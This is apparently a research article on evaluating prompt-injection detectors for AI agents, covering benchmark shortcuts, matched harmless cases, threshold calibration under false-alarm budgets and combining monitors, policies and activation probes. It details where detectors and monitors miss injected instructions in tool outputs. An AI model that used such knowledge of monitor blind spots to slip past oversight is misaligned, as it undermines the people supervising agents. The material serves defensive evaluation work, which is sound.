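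The same problem affects real detectors. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on 4,987 failed AgentDojo attacks. A word-frequency classifier trained on AgentDojo flagged 31% of them. AlignmentCheck, which reads only the user's request and the agent's actions, flagged 21% with Llama 3.3 70B as its model and 6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These alarms count as catches under an exposure label but as false alarms under an execution label. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by covering only the review of a fully specified call or message just before it takes effect. It treats detecting malicious content and judging a finished run as separate tasks.

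### Harmless cases that differ only in the injection

Tests of injection probes usually take their negative examples from attacked runs. Each example is a moment just before the agent acts. The moment after the agent reads the planted text is positive, and the run's other moments are negative. Positives and negatives then differ in whether the agent has just read the planted text, but also in where they fall in the conversation and how much text the agent has just read.

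Kale and Vishwanath tested how much of a probe's score could come from those other differences. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs on each of six open models, covering every pair of user task and attacker task, six attack wordings, and runs without an attack. They trained a classifier on seven numbers that contain nothing about the model or the meaning of the text. Four give the position in the conversation, such as the step number, and three give the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. On the standard test, which uses applications that were also in the training data, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The probes, built with Dong and colleagues' method, reached 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

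A near-perfect score on this test is therefore no evidence that a probe detects injections. To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with other cases at the same moment of the same task:

- The clean twin is that moment in a clean run. In 85 to 89% of the pairs they checked, the two prompts were identical apart from the injected text.
- The look-alike keeps the attack's formatting, a block addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name, but contains a harmless notice, for instance that a meeting has moved to Friday.
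- The harmless instruction is a plain sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack is the attacker's request without the formatting, which a good probe should still flag.

They then trained a second set of probes, adding clean runs, twins and look-alikes as matched negatives and plain-text attacks as extra positives. The table gives the share of cases flagged at the default threshold of 0.5, as medians over the six models. These rates are per moment, not per run.

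| Case | Standard probe, seen applications | Matched negatives, seen applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched negatives, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes responded mostly to the point in the conversation and to text that looks like an instruction. They had also learned something about the injection, since they still ranked attacks above their clean counterparts with a median AUROC of 0.87 in seen applications. Training on matched negatives raised that to 0.98. The standard test did not show this difference, because both sets of probes scored near 1.00 on it.

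Each addition to the training data reduced the classifier's reliance on the shortcut it targeted. With the same classifier and layer, adding twins (clean runs of the same tasks) cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%, so random harmless traffic is a poor substitute for twins. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the classifier still flagged 37% of twins.

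All the training look-alikes used one format, and the improved probes still flagged 49% of the same harmless notices in seen applications when these appeared behind two of AgentDojo's other attack prefixes. The default threshold also makes the standard probe look worse than it would be in careful use, because most clean twins score below a stricter threshold. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the training applications' normal tool outputs, the standard probes caught 79% of successful attacks in seen applications and the improved probes caught 95%. Most of that gain came from a better classifier, which reached 91% on the standard data. In new applications, however, with the threshold set on each application's own normal traffic, the standard probes caught 87% and the improved probes 74%.

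Text classifiers learn these shortcuts too. A simple word-frequency filter flagged 81% of look-alikes in applications seen in training when it was trained on the standard data, and 4% when it was trained on the matched data. If a probe is trained with matched negatives and the text filter it is compared with isn't, the comparison mostly measures the difference in training data.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* obtains reliable harmless cases without running an LLM. AgentDojo supplies a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, and a program executes those calls. The resulting 339 tool outputs from the 97 tasks are harmless by construction. For the attacked versions, the program repeats the calls with injections in place and labels an output as injected if it differs from the clean one. Searching for the planted string would miss some cases, because AgentDojo wraps long text onto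 new lines when it formats an output. This method tests filters on tool outputs, but it doesn't show what an agent would have done.

Harmless tool outputs exposed false alarms that tests on ordinary prose would miss. ProtectAI v2, a released injection classifier, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails at its default threshold, but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 67% of those from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. Another classifier, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

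A detector's test results depend on the mix of harmless cases as well as their quality. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, a logistic regression on tool names and simple behavioural counts, flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs in AgentDrift, 39% of hard ones (harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks) and 22% of failed attacks. Its AUROC was 0.879, but they calculated that if 2% of runs were attacked, its precision (the share of alarms that are real) would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only hard ones. With the benchmark's own mix it would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. In the eleven published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

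### What to keep out of the training data

AgentDojo reuses the same user tasks, attacker goals and attack wordings in many combinations, so a random split puts each of them in both the training and test sets. A detector can then score well by recognising a task, goal or wording it saw in training.

The goals and wordings are especially easy to recognise. Abbasi and colleagues found that at least one of five fixed strings occurred in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that only searches for those strings has an AUROC of 0.998. AgentDojo also uses the same attacker bank account throughout the banking tasks and the same attacker email address in both the office and travel tasks. Kale and Vishwanath point out that part of their probes' success in seen applications may come from these strings, and they did not test with new ones.

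Holding out user tasks sometimes makes little difference. Abbasi and colleagues found no clear loss on unseen tasks in AgentDrift, whereas Zavrak's metadata classifier scored 0.898 with a random split and 0.64 on unseen tasks. A likely reason is that all tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, so a new task there adds no new tool names.

New tools hurt detector performance far more. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appears in the training data. They hid a growing share of the tool names at test time and changed nothing else.

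| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on behavioural counts only | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Regression on counts and tool names | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 |

The detectors' ranking reverses completely, with the switch somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. The neural network had an input for "unknown tool", but every tool in its training data was known, so it never learned to use that input. When training replaced one tool name in five with "unknown", the network kept an AUROC of 0.794 with no tools known and performed as well as before with all tools known. An evaluator who tests only on familiar tools would choose the original network, which would be the wrong choice for an operator who later connects new tools. The network's false-alarm rate at a threshold fixed in training also rose from 4.5%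 to 74%.

Dong and colleagues used one of the strictest splits for probes. They trained on eight combinations of application, attack wording and agent instructions, and tested on 16 in which all three were new. Across eight models, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, but they chose that layer by its score on the same test. Even this split can't reveal a shortcut present in both the training and test data, such as the injection's position in the conversation, so matched negatives are necessary as well as held-out data.

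A detector can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on 18 datasets of single prompts. Six contained only attacks and five only harmless text, so knowing a prompt's source was often enough to classify it. A separate classifier on the model's activations identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test sets both included prompts from every dataset, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, splitting the data the first way overstated the score by 8.0 to 16.5 points, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't close the gap.

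A detector trained on one agent benchmark can do no better than guessing on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where all five scored between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs trained on AgentDojo scored 0.74 to 0.996 on user tasks they had not seen, so AgentDojo isn't too hard for them. The benchmarks differ in their tools, labels, attacks and agent models, so the cause is unclear. One possible cause is the length of tool outputs, which provided much of the behavioural signal in AgentDrift but correlated slightly in the opposite direction in AgentDojo.

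AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B. That score may be slightly high because its developer, Meta, had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. Its built-in decision rule also flagged 17% of harmless runs, so if 2% of runs were attacks, only about one alarm in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 4% of harmless runs on AgentDojo but 31% on AgentDrift. A detector can therefore still rank attacks above harmless runs on new data even if its false-alarm rate changes.

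Released injection filters show a different pattern. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared fifteen of them on the tool outputs of AgentDojo and τ-bench and on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code answers with planted instructions. The table gives the catch rates of five of these filters at a 1% false-alarm rate, with both rates measured per item.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
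|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Sheltron | 20% | 95% | 57% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For the filters' catch rates, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. For false-alarm rates on harmless tool outputs at the default thresholds, it was 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. A team can therefore learn something about false alarms from someone else's benchmark, but little about which filter will catch the most attacks. The catch rates are also slightly too high, because the study set each threshold on the same harmless outputs it used for testing.

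The training data explains part of this. PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts without a tool output around them. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing attacks it was trained on and 56% of those containing other attacks, so training on the wording gave it no advantage. The part of Horizon-Labs's training data that the study could check shared no attack text with any of the three benchmarks. Horizon-Labs was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and led both agent benchmarks. The form of a filter's training inputs seems to be a better guide for choosing one than its benchmark score.

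Training a probe to recognise wrong tool calls in harmless runs might remove the need to collect attacks. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested this with three models on AgentDojo. They counted a step as an error if its tool calls did not match the benchmark's reference calls, whatever the reason. Under prompt injection, the probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, about the same as in harmless runs. The entropy of the tool call, a measure of how unsure the model is of each token as it writes the call, had a higher AUROC of 0.72 to 0.82.

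The probe on Qwen2.5-14B did worse than guessing in one condition, which Bhandari and Lingthep call system override. It scored 0.431 there, while entropy scored 0.758. The six differences that remained significant after correction for 72 comparisons all came from this model and condition, so there is little evidence that probes are worse in general, and none that they are better. Bhandari and Lingthep's label also differs from the three events above, because an honest mistake counts as an error and a successful injection affects the label only through the calls it changes.

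### Which attacks, and on which agents

Even with good labels and splits, a catch rate is an average over the attacks the evaluator included. In the BIPIA results from *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Sheltron caught 87% of injections that change how the agent answers the user's own question, for instance by having it reply in code, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model prompted to judge whether the text asks for something the user did not request, caught 1% of the first group and 61% of the second. Changing the mix of these two groups in a test set can therefore change which detector has the higher catch rate.

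| Test set | Sheltron | Qwen judge | Either one | Gain from adding the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% changed answers, 10% code attacks | 80% | 7% | 84–87% | 4.5–7 points |
| 10% changed answers, 90% code attacks | 23% | 55% | 64–78% | 40.5–55 points |

The values are ranges because the published figures don't show which attacks both detectors missed. The detectors are the same in both rows, so the judge's value as a second detector depends almost entirely on the mix of attacks. A single figure for overlap would also depend on that mix.

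A test set may leave out whole groups of attacks. All of AgentDojo's attacks are meant to make the agent take an action. BIPIA also has injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA, none of the detectors and judges caught more than 39% of these injections. An evaluator who used only AgentDojo would miss this shared weakness.

The agent's model also affects the mix of attacks that count as positives. If the label is execution, the positives are the attacks that the agent obeyed, which are not a random sample of all attacks. In new applications, Qwen3.5-9B obeyed 49% of the attacks that Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe caught and 8% of those it missed, so the probe's catch rate was much higher on successful attacks than on all attacks. Two of the six models, gpt-oss and Gemma-4, obeyed caught and missed attacks about equally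 often, so the direction of this effect has to be checked for each model.

Old recordings also distort the results. In the AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o supplied 81% of the compromised runs, so a catch rate on that data mostly reflects how one outdated model behaves after a hijack. Newer models resist many of the same attacks, so collecting new compromised runs takes more attempts. At the 0.5% success rate that Dziemian and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5, an evaluator would need about 20,000 attempts to collect 100 successes.

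Settings that seem unrelated to security can also change which attacks succeed. Jia and colleagues found that turning on reasoning lowered attack success for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the banking tasks, moving the tool descriptions to after the newest tool output cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 48% to 29%. The test agent should therefore have the same model, prompt layout and reasoning setting as the one the operator will deploy.

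The method used to generate attacks can also favor certain kinds. The framework in *Blocking at the Boundary* starts from a complete harmless run and keeps only attacks that reach their target while the user's task continues. Every attack in the test therefore succeeds and has a matching harmless run, but attacks that disrupt the task are left out. Results on any fixed set of attacks also don't establish an upper limit on what an attacker who adapts to the detectors could achieve.

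### Checklist for the test set

1. Label exposure and execution separately in every run, and adoption where the tool calls show it. Compare the detectors on one of these labels.
2. Keep attacks that the agent read and ignored as a class of their own, and report the alarm rate on them separately.
3. Take each label from the same run that the detectors scored. If the agent reasons before acting, run each case several times.
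4. For every attacked run, include a clean run of the same user task. Write look-alikes in every attack format, and add harmless instructions addressed to people.
5. Train one baseline on position and length and another on word frequencies. If either comes close to the detectors, fix the test set before comparing them.
6. Put user tasks, attacker goals and attack wordings that are absent from training into the test, and change the attacker's account numbers and addresses.
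7. Report tool coverage, and include a test in which about half the tool calls use new tools.
8. Find out what each released detector was trained on, and whether its developers tuned any prompt on the benchmark.
9. Report catch rates and joint misses for each attack group, with the agent's model, its settings and the share of attacks that succeeded.
10. Repeat the comparison on a second benchmark or on the operator's own tool outputs, with thresholds fixed beforehand. If a trained detector fails there, train the same design on part of the new data to see whether the task or the transfer is to blame.

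## Setting thresholds within a false-alarm budget

A detector's threshold should depend on how many false alarms the operator has time to investigate. Suppose an email assistant completes 10,000 runs a day and the operator can investigate 20 alarms a day. Nearly all the runs are harmless, so at most about 0.2% of harmless runs can raise an alarm. This percentage is the false-alarm budget, written α below. If several detectors can each raise an alarm, their combined false alarms must stay within α.

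The evaluator needs three separate sets of runs to train the detector, set the threshold, and test the result. The second, called the calibration set, needs only harmless runs. The evaluator scores the test set once, after fixing everything else. A threshold chosen on the test set meets the budget there by construction, so its false-alarm rate on that set is weak evidence of its rate on new runs.

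Published rates don't always correspond to a usable threshold. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) rechecked 21 published configurations of DonkeyRail, a detector that compares an agent's output with the text it has read. All the published rates came from interpolating between points on a curve. Applying the threshold directly changed the false-alarm rate in 19 of the 21 configurations.

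### The unit of alarm

The unit for the false-alarm budget should be whatever a reviewer examines as a single item. If the email assistant pauses at each suspicious call and asks for approval, the unit is the call. If a reviewer reads the whole run once, however many steps raised an alarm, the unit is the run. If the program retries a failed task several times and a reviewer handles all the attempts together, the unit is the user task.

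Counting false alarms per tool output or per task makes a large difference. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports the share of harmless AgentDojo tool outputs that each filter flagged at its default threshold, and the share of tasks with at least one flagged output.

| Filter | Tool outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% |
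| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |

Prompt Guard 1 flags more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but would stop fewer tasks, because more of its false alarms fall in the same tasks. The percentages for ProtectAI v1 correspond to 12 flagged outputs in 12 different tasks, so each false alarm would stop a different task.

### How repeated chances add up

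Suppose each step of a harmless run has a chance p of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent. The chance that n steps all stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one alarm is

R = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 5%, the run's false-alarm rate is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

Steps of the same run are rarely independent. A monitor that finds a task suspicious at step 3 will probably still find it suspicious at step 4. Without the assumption of independence, all that follows from p is

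p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np).

R can't be smaller than p, because an alarm at any step is an alarm on the run. It equals p if the same runs raise an alarm at every step. R can't be larger than np, the sum of the chances for all n steps, because that sum counts a run twice if it raises two alarms. It equals np if no run raises more than one alarm, as with ProtectAI v1. For ten steps at 5%, R could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Gao points out that collecting more step-level data doesn't narrow this range, because that data doesn't show how the alarms group into runs.

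An operator could divide the false-alarm budget by the number of steps in a run, which keeps the false-alarm rate within budget however the step scores are related. With a 1% budget and forty steps, each step gets 0.025%, which is usually far stricter than necessary. It is simpler to score each calibration run by its highest step score and set the threshold on those run scores, which already reflect any dependence between steps. The calibration runs then need the same mix of lengths as the real ones, because a longer run has more chances to raise an alarm.

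### A threshold from the highest harmless scores

The threshold can be set using m independent harmless calibration units, each represented by its highest score. The threshold is the r-th highest of these m scores, and only scores strictly above it raise an alarm. If no scores are tied, r − 1 of the calibration units would have raised an alarm.

Choosing the r that makes 5% of the calibration units raise an alarm can give a true false-alarm rate above 5%, where the true rate is the rate in the whole population that the units came from. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 harmless cases. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. The highest scores in a sample depend partly on chance, and a sample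 with too few high-scoring harmless cases gives a threshold that is too low.

The size of this risk can be calculated exactly. Call the highest-scoring share α of all harmless units the tail. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if the threshold lies below the tail, which happens when fewer than r calibration units landed in it. Each unit lands there with probability α, so

P(true rate > α) = Σ_{i=0}^{r−1} C(m, i) α^i (1 − α)^{m−i},

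where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. Ties can only make this probability smaller. The operator picks δ, the acceptable chance of ending up over budget, and uses the largest r for which the sum is at most δ.

The strictest choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. It fails only if all m units missed the tail, so the condition is (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − α) is negative, gives the minimum sample

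m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) states the same minimum. For a 5% budget at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59 independent harmless units. A 1% budget needs 299. The next table gives the minimum at 95% confidence when the operator allows one or two alarms in the calibration set.

| Budget | No calibration alarms | One allowed | Two allowed |
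|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The same numbers apply to a tool-call policy that can only allow or block. A policy that blocks one of 473 harmless runs fits a 1% budget. If it blocks five, it exceeds the budget, and because it has no threshold to raise, the developer has to rewrite the rules and check them on new harmless runs.

Collecting more than the minimum of 59 units is worthwhile because one odd email can set the threshold in a sample that small. With 59 units, the true false-alarm rate averages 1 in 60, or 1.7%, so the operator uses only a third of the 5% budget and misses attacks that a lower threshold would have caught. In one of Gao's data sets, with 372 harmless requests for calibration, the same budget allowed a threshold at the 12th-highest score.

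*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the high-probability guarantee above with a weaker one that controls the false-alarm rate on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The weaker guarantee needs fewer units. If k of the m harmless calibration units raise an alarm, it requires (k + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ α. If none do, 19 units are enough for a 5% budget and 99 for 1%. For 100 harmless units and a 5% budget, the rules compare as follows:

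| Rule | Calibration alarms allowed | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Match the budget on the sample | 5 | 62% |
| Control on average | 4 | 44% |
| Control with 95% confidence | 1 | 4% |

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of control on maths solutions and harmful chats, using a single threshold and counting false alarms per sequence. Both met their guarantees, and average control caught more errors on the maths problems. However, average control limits the false-alarm rate only on average across possible calibration sets. An operator has just one set, and if it is unlucky, the actual rate can exceed the budget. The stricter rule therefore seems better when a false alarm stops a user's task, while average control may be enough when a false alarm only triggers another check.

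### When to abstain

If there are fewer harmless units than the minimum, even the highest harmless score is too low to be a safe threshold. The detector should then abstain, meaning it raises no alarms and its developer reports that no threshold could be set. Reporting a false-alarm rate of 0% would be technically true but misleading.

Gao set no threshold for a 10% or 5% budget on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of agents that use business software in a browser. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless units, and the formula requires 29 for a 10% budget and 59 for 5%. An operator in this position can collect more harmless runs, which is relatively easy because nobody has to attack the agent, or accept a larger budget of about 12%, for which 23 units are enough.

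The sample size in the formula is the number of independent units, which is often far smaller than the number of rows in the data. Xiao set a threshold for DonkeyRail on 192 harmless replies from each of two agent models, and none raised an alarm. If the replies were independent, the true false-alarm rate for each model would be at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. On another 192 replies per model, this time to new requests, DonkeyRail flagged 15 from one model (7.8%) and 69 from the other (35.9%).

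The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, each used with eight source texts. Counting templates rather than replies raises the limit from 1.5% to 11.7%, which would cover the first result but not the second. The new requests also came with source texts in different formats, so the calibration replies may no longer have been representative, and collecting more of the same kind wouldn't have fixed that.

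A threshold can also meet the false-alarm budget but catch too few attacks to be useful. At its calibrated threshold, DonkeyRail caught one of 19 outputs that carried an attack on to later agents, compared with 11 at its default threshold. Operators should therefore set a minimum catch rate before the test, as Gao did with 80%, and leave the detector off if it falls short.

### Why Gao's thresholds failed on AgentDojo

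Gao ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent ten times on each AgentDojo case, using the same attack wording throughout. The monitors scored runs after the agent had read the injection but before its next call, predicting whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. Attempts in which the agent read the injection but didn't carry out that goal counted as harmless.

Each case, with all ten of its attempts, counted as one unit. A case was a false alarm if any harmless attempt scored above the threshold, and a catch if any harmful attempt did. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one harmless attempt and 38 had at least one harmful attempt, so 31 had both and counted towards both rates. Counting by case suits a system that retries its tasks and reviews the attempts together.

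The probe that caught nothing at the 5% setting, despite its AUROC of 0.92, read activations averaged over the whole request. It also raised no false alarms at that setting, and at the 10% setting it caught four of the 38 positive cases. Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, caught 20 at the 10% setting but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 harmless cases (18.7%). A text-based monitor and a combination of that monitor with the probe each raised 15 false alarms (20.0%).

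Gao had 100 harmless calibration cases, enough to set the 5% threshold at the second-highest score and the 10% threshold at the fifth-highest. A shortage of harmless units, which stopped the ST-WebAgentBench test, therefore doesn't explain Gao's results.

The misses at 5% occurred because the attacks did not score above the few highest-scoring harmless attempts. More calibration data would place the threshold more precisely but would not raise the attacks' scores above it.

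Other detectors have the same weakness. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied jailbreaks, which are user prompts written to get past a model's safety training. On one family of jailbreaks against Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At 7.6% it caught all of them, so most of these attacks must have scored just below the first threshold. Such a large difference is a good reason to check catch rates at nearby budgets, on separate attack data, before settling on one. At a 1% budget, none of the detectors that used the model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average across twelve families, though their average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

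Filters for prompt injection did no better in *From Detection to Decision* (2026), catching between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found that some models with a high AUROC did poorly under strict false-alarm limits, and suggests that badly calibrated probabilities may be the cause. It mentions temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more realistic, but leaves open whether this would help. Temperature scaling can't help a single-score detector whose threshold is set by ranking the scores of harmless inputs, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

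Training a detector specifically for low false-alarm rates might help. In an exploratory test on predicting whether a model will refuse a request, Gao trained a probe to rank well only in the range of 0 to 10% false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its catch rate rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. When the training was aimed at 5%, the catch rate fell from 72% to 57%, so the method doesn't help reliably.

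The excess false alarms at the 10% setting have a different cause, a shift between the calibration cases and the test cases. With the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores, about four of the 75 harmless test cases should have raised an alarm, and 14 did. Gao calculates that if both sets came from the same population, 14 or more alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time. The agent, the attack and the code were the same in both sets, but the user tasks differed.

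Tehabsim and colleagues found a larger shift when they set thresholds on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to prompts from real users. MTK's false-alarm rate was meant to be 5% but came out at 11.6 to 27.2%, depending on the model. Calibrating on an equally small sample of real prompts gave fewer false alarms, so sample size was not the cause. However, correcting the threshold also meant catching fewer attacks. On Llama-2, a linear probe caught 95% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, at a false-alarm rate of about 20%, but only 71% with a threshold set on real prompts.

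Operators should therefore calibrate on harmless runs from their own agent, and recalibrate when the model, the tools or the kind of work changes. Live traffic could contain an attack that nobody noticed. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 299 runs has about a 3% chance of containing at least one, and if the threshold is the highest score in the sample, that attack could determine the threshold. A larger sample makes the threshold less sensitive to a single attack, because it allows one or two calibration runs to score above the threshold.

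Detectors can also stay within a budget set across all runs while having a high false-alarm rate in one application. At the 5% setting, Gao's text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where both of its false alarms occurred. Two alarms are too few to estimate a rate for Slack, and setting a separate threshold for each application would require the minimum number of harmless units in each.

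Gao's figures come from one 7B model and one attack wording, so they don't establish general rates for activation probes. They also depend heavily on the ten-attempt unit. When Gao counted only the first attempt and set new thresholds, the text-based monitor's catch rate at the 5% setting was 36% instead of 5%, although only 14 cases were positive. Thresholds for an agent that tries each task once therefore need to be calibrated and tested separately.

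### When attacks are rare

If a share π of runs is under attack, the share of alarms that are genuine is

π · catch rate / (π · catch rate + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate).

Suppose one run in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million runs there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs, so only about one in 112 of its alarms is genuine.

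Catching more attacks barely helps, since catching all 100 would raise the share of alarms that are genuine to only 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 47%, if the detector could still catch 90% of attacks at the higher threshold. Certifying the 0.01% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence takes 29,956 independent harmless runs.

A test set made up mostly of attacks hides this problem. In the benchmark mix of *From Detection to Decision*, 88.2% of the cases were attacks, and at that share 99.9% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine. The example also assumes a higher catch rate than the study's best, which was 12.5% at a 1% false-alarm rate. With that catch rate and the example's share of attacks, there would be about 800 false alarms for every genuine one.

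For the email assistant with 10,000 runs a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 100 false alarms a day for, on average, one attack. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend more than eight hours a day looking for that attack. Blocking every flagged run would stop about 100 harmless tasks a day. A 1% threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which runs a second detector should examine.

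## Combining the three signals into one alarm

An alarm can stop a run, count as one vote among several, or send the run to another detector for further checking. To illustrate how much this choice matters, suppose a transcript monitor, a tool-call policy and an activation probe check the same 200 attacked runs and 1,000 harmless runs at fixed thresholds. The attacked runs divide as follows.

| Detectors that raise an alarm | Attacked runs |
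|---|---|
| Monitor, policy and probe | 50 |
| Monitor and policy | 24 |
| Monitor and probe | 40 |
| Policy and probe | 14 |
| Monitor only | 16 |
| Policy only | 22 |
| Probe only | 14 |
| None | 20 |

### Any detector, two of three, or all

Let M, P and A be 1 if the monitor, the policy and the activation probe, respectively, raise an alarm at any step of the run, and 0 otherwise. The simplest rules count how many of the three raise an alarm.

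| Rule | Alarm if | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | M = 1 | 130 | 20 |
| Policy alone | P = 1 | 110 | 10 |
| Probe alone | A = 1 | 118 | 20 |
| Any fires | M + P + A ≥ 1 | 180 | 44 |
| Two of three | M + P + A ≥ 2 | 128 | 6 |
| All fire | M + P + A = 3 | 50 | 0 |

An attacker has to get past all three detectors to escape the any-fires rule. But the rule also combines the detectors' false alarms. The three detectors raise 50 false alarms on 44 harmless runs, because six of those runs trigger two detectors each. Nearly every run also needs all three detectors, since checking can stop early only after an alarm and most runs are harmless.

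Under the all-fire rule, an attacker only has to get past one detector. In the email run, the rule couldn't raise an alarm before step 4, when the policy first fires. However, it needs few monitor calls, because the program can run the probe first and call the monitor only if the probe fires, which happens in 2% of harmless runs.

Requiring at least two of the three detectors to fire catches almost as many attacks as the monitor alone, with less than a third of its false alarms. This rule misses the 52 attacks that only one detector caught, including 22 that only the policy caught, by detecting a forbidden call. The program also has to store earlier alarms, because the monitor may fire at step 2 and the policy only at step 4.

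Whether catching those 52 attacks justifies the extra false alarms depends on how common attacks are. If one run in 1,000 is attacked, then in a million runs the any-fires rule catches 260 more attacks than the two-of-three rule and raises about 38,000 more false alarms. That is about 146 more false alarms for each extra attack caught, which is probably too many if an alarm stops the user's task.

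### Comparing at the same number of false alarms

The any-fires rule catches 50 more attacks than the monitor, the best single detector, but it also raises 24 more false alarms. A fair comparison allows the monitor as many false alarms as the rule, 44. If lowering the monitor's threshold to that point raises its catches to 146, the rule's fair gain is 34 attacks, or 17 percentage points. The other 16 come from accepting more false alarms, which doesn't require a second detector.

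The evaluator should loosen the probe's threshold until it gives 44 false alarms as well, because the best single detector at 20 false alarms may not be the best at 44. For two-of-three, the evaluator should instead raise the monitor's threshold until it gives six false alarms. The monitor would then catch at most 130 attacks, so two-of-three catches more if the stricter threshold makes the monitor miss more than two of those 130.

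The policy accounts for most of the 34 attacks. Adding it to the monitor catches 36 new attacks, with at most 10 new false alarms. Adding the probe after that catches 14 more, with 14 to 20 more false alarms. At the average rate in this example, loosening the monitor enough to add that many false alarms would catch another 9 to 13 attacks, though the policy may already catch some of them. The probe therefore adds little to this hybrid, even though it catches more attacks than the policy when each is used alone.

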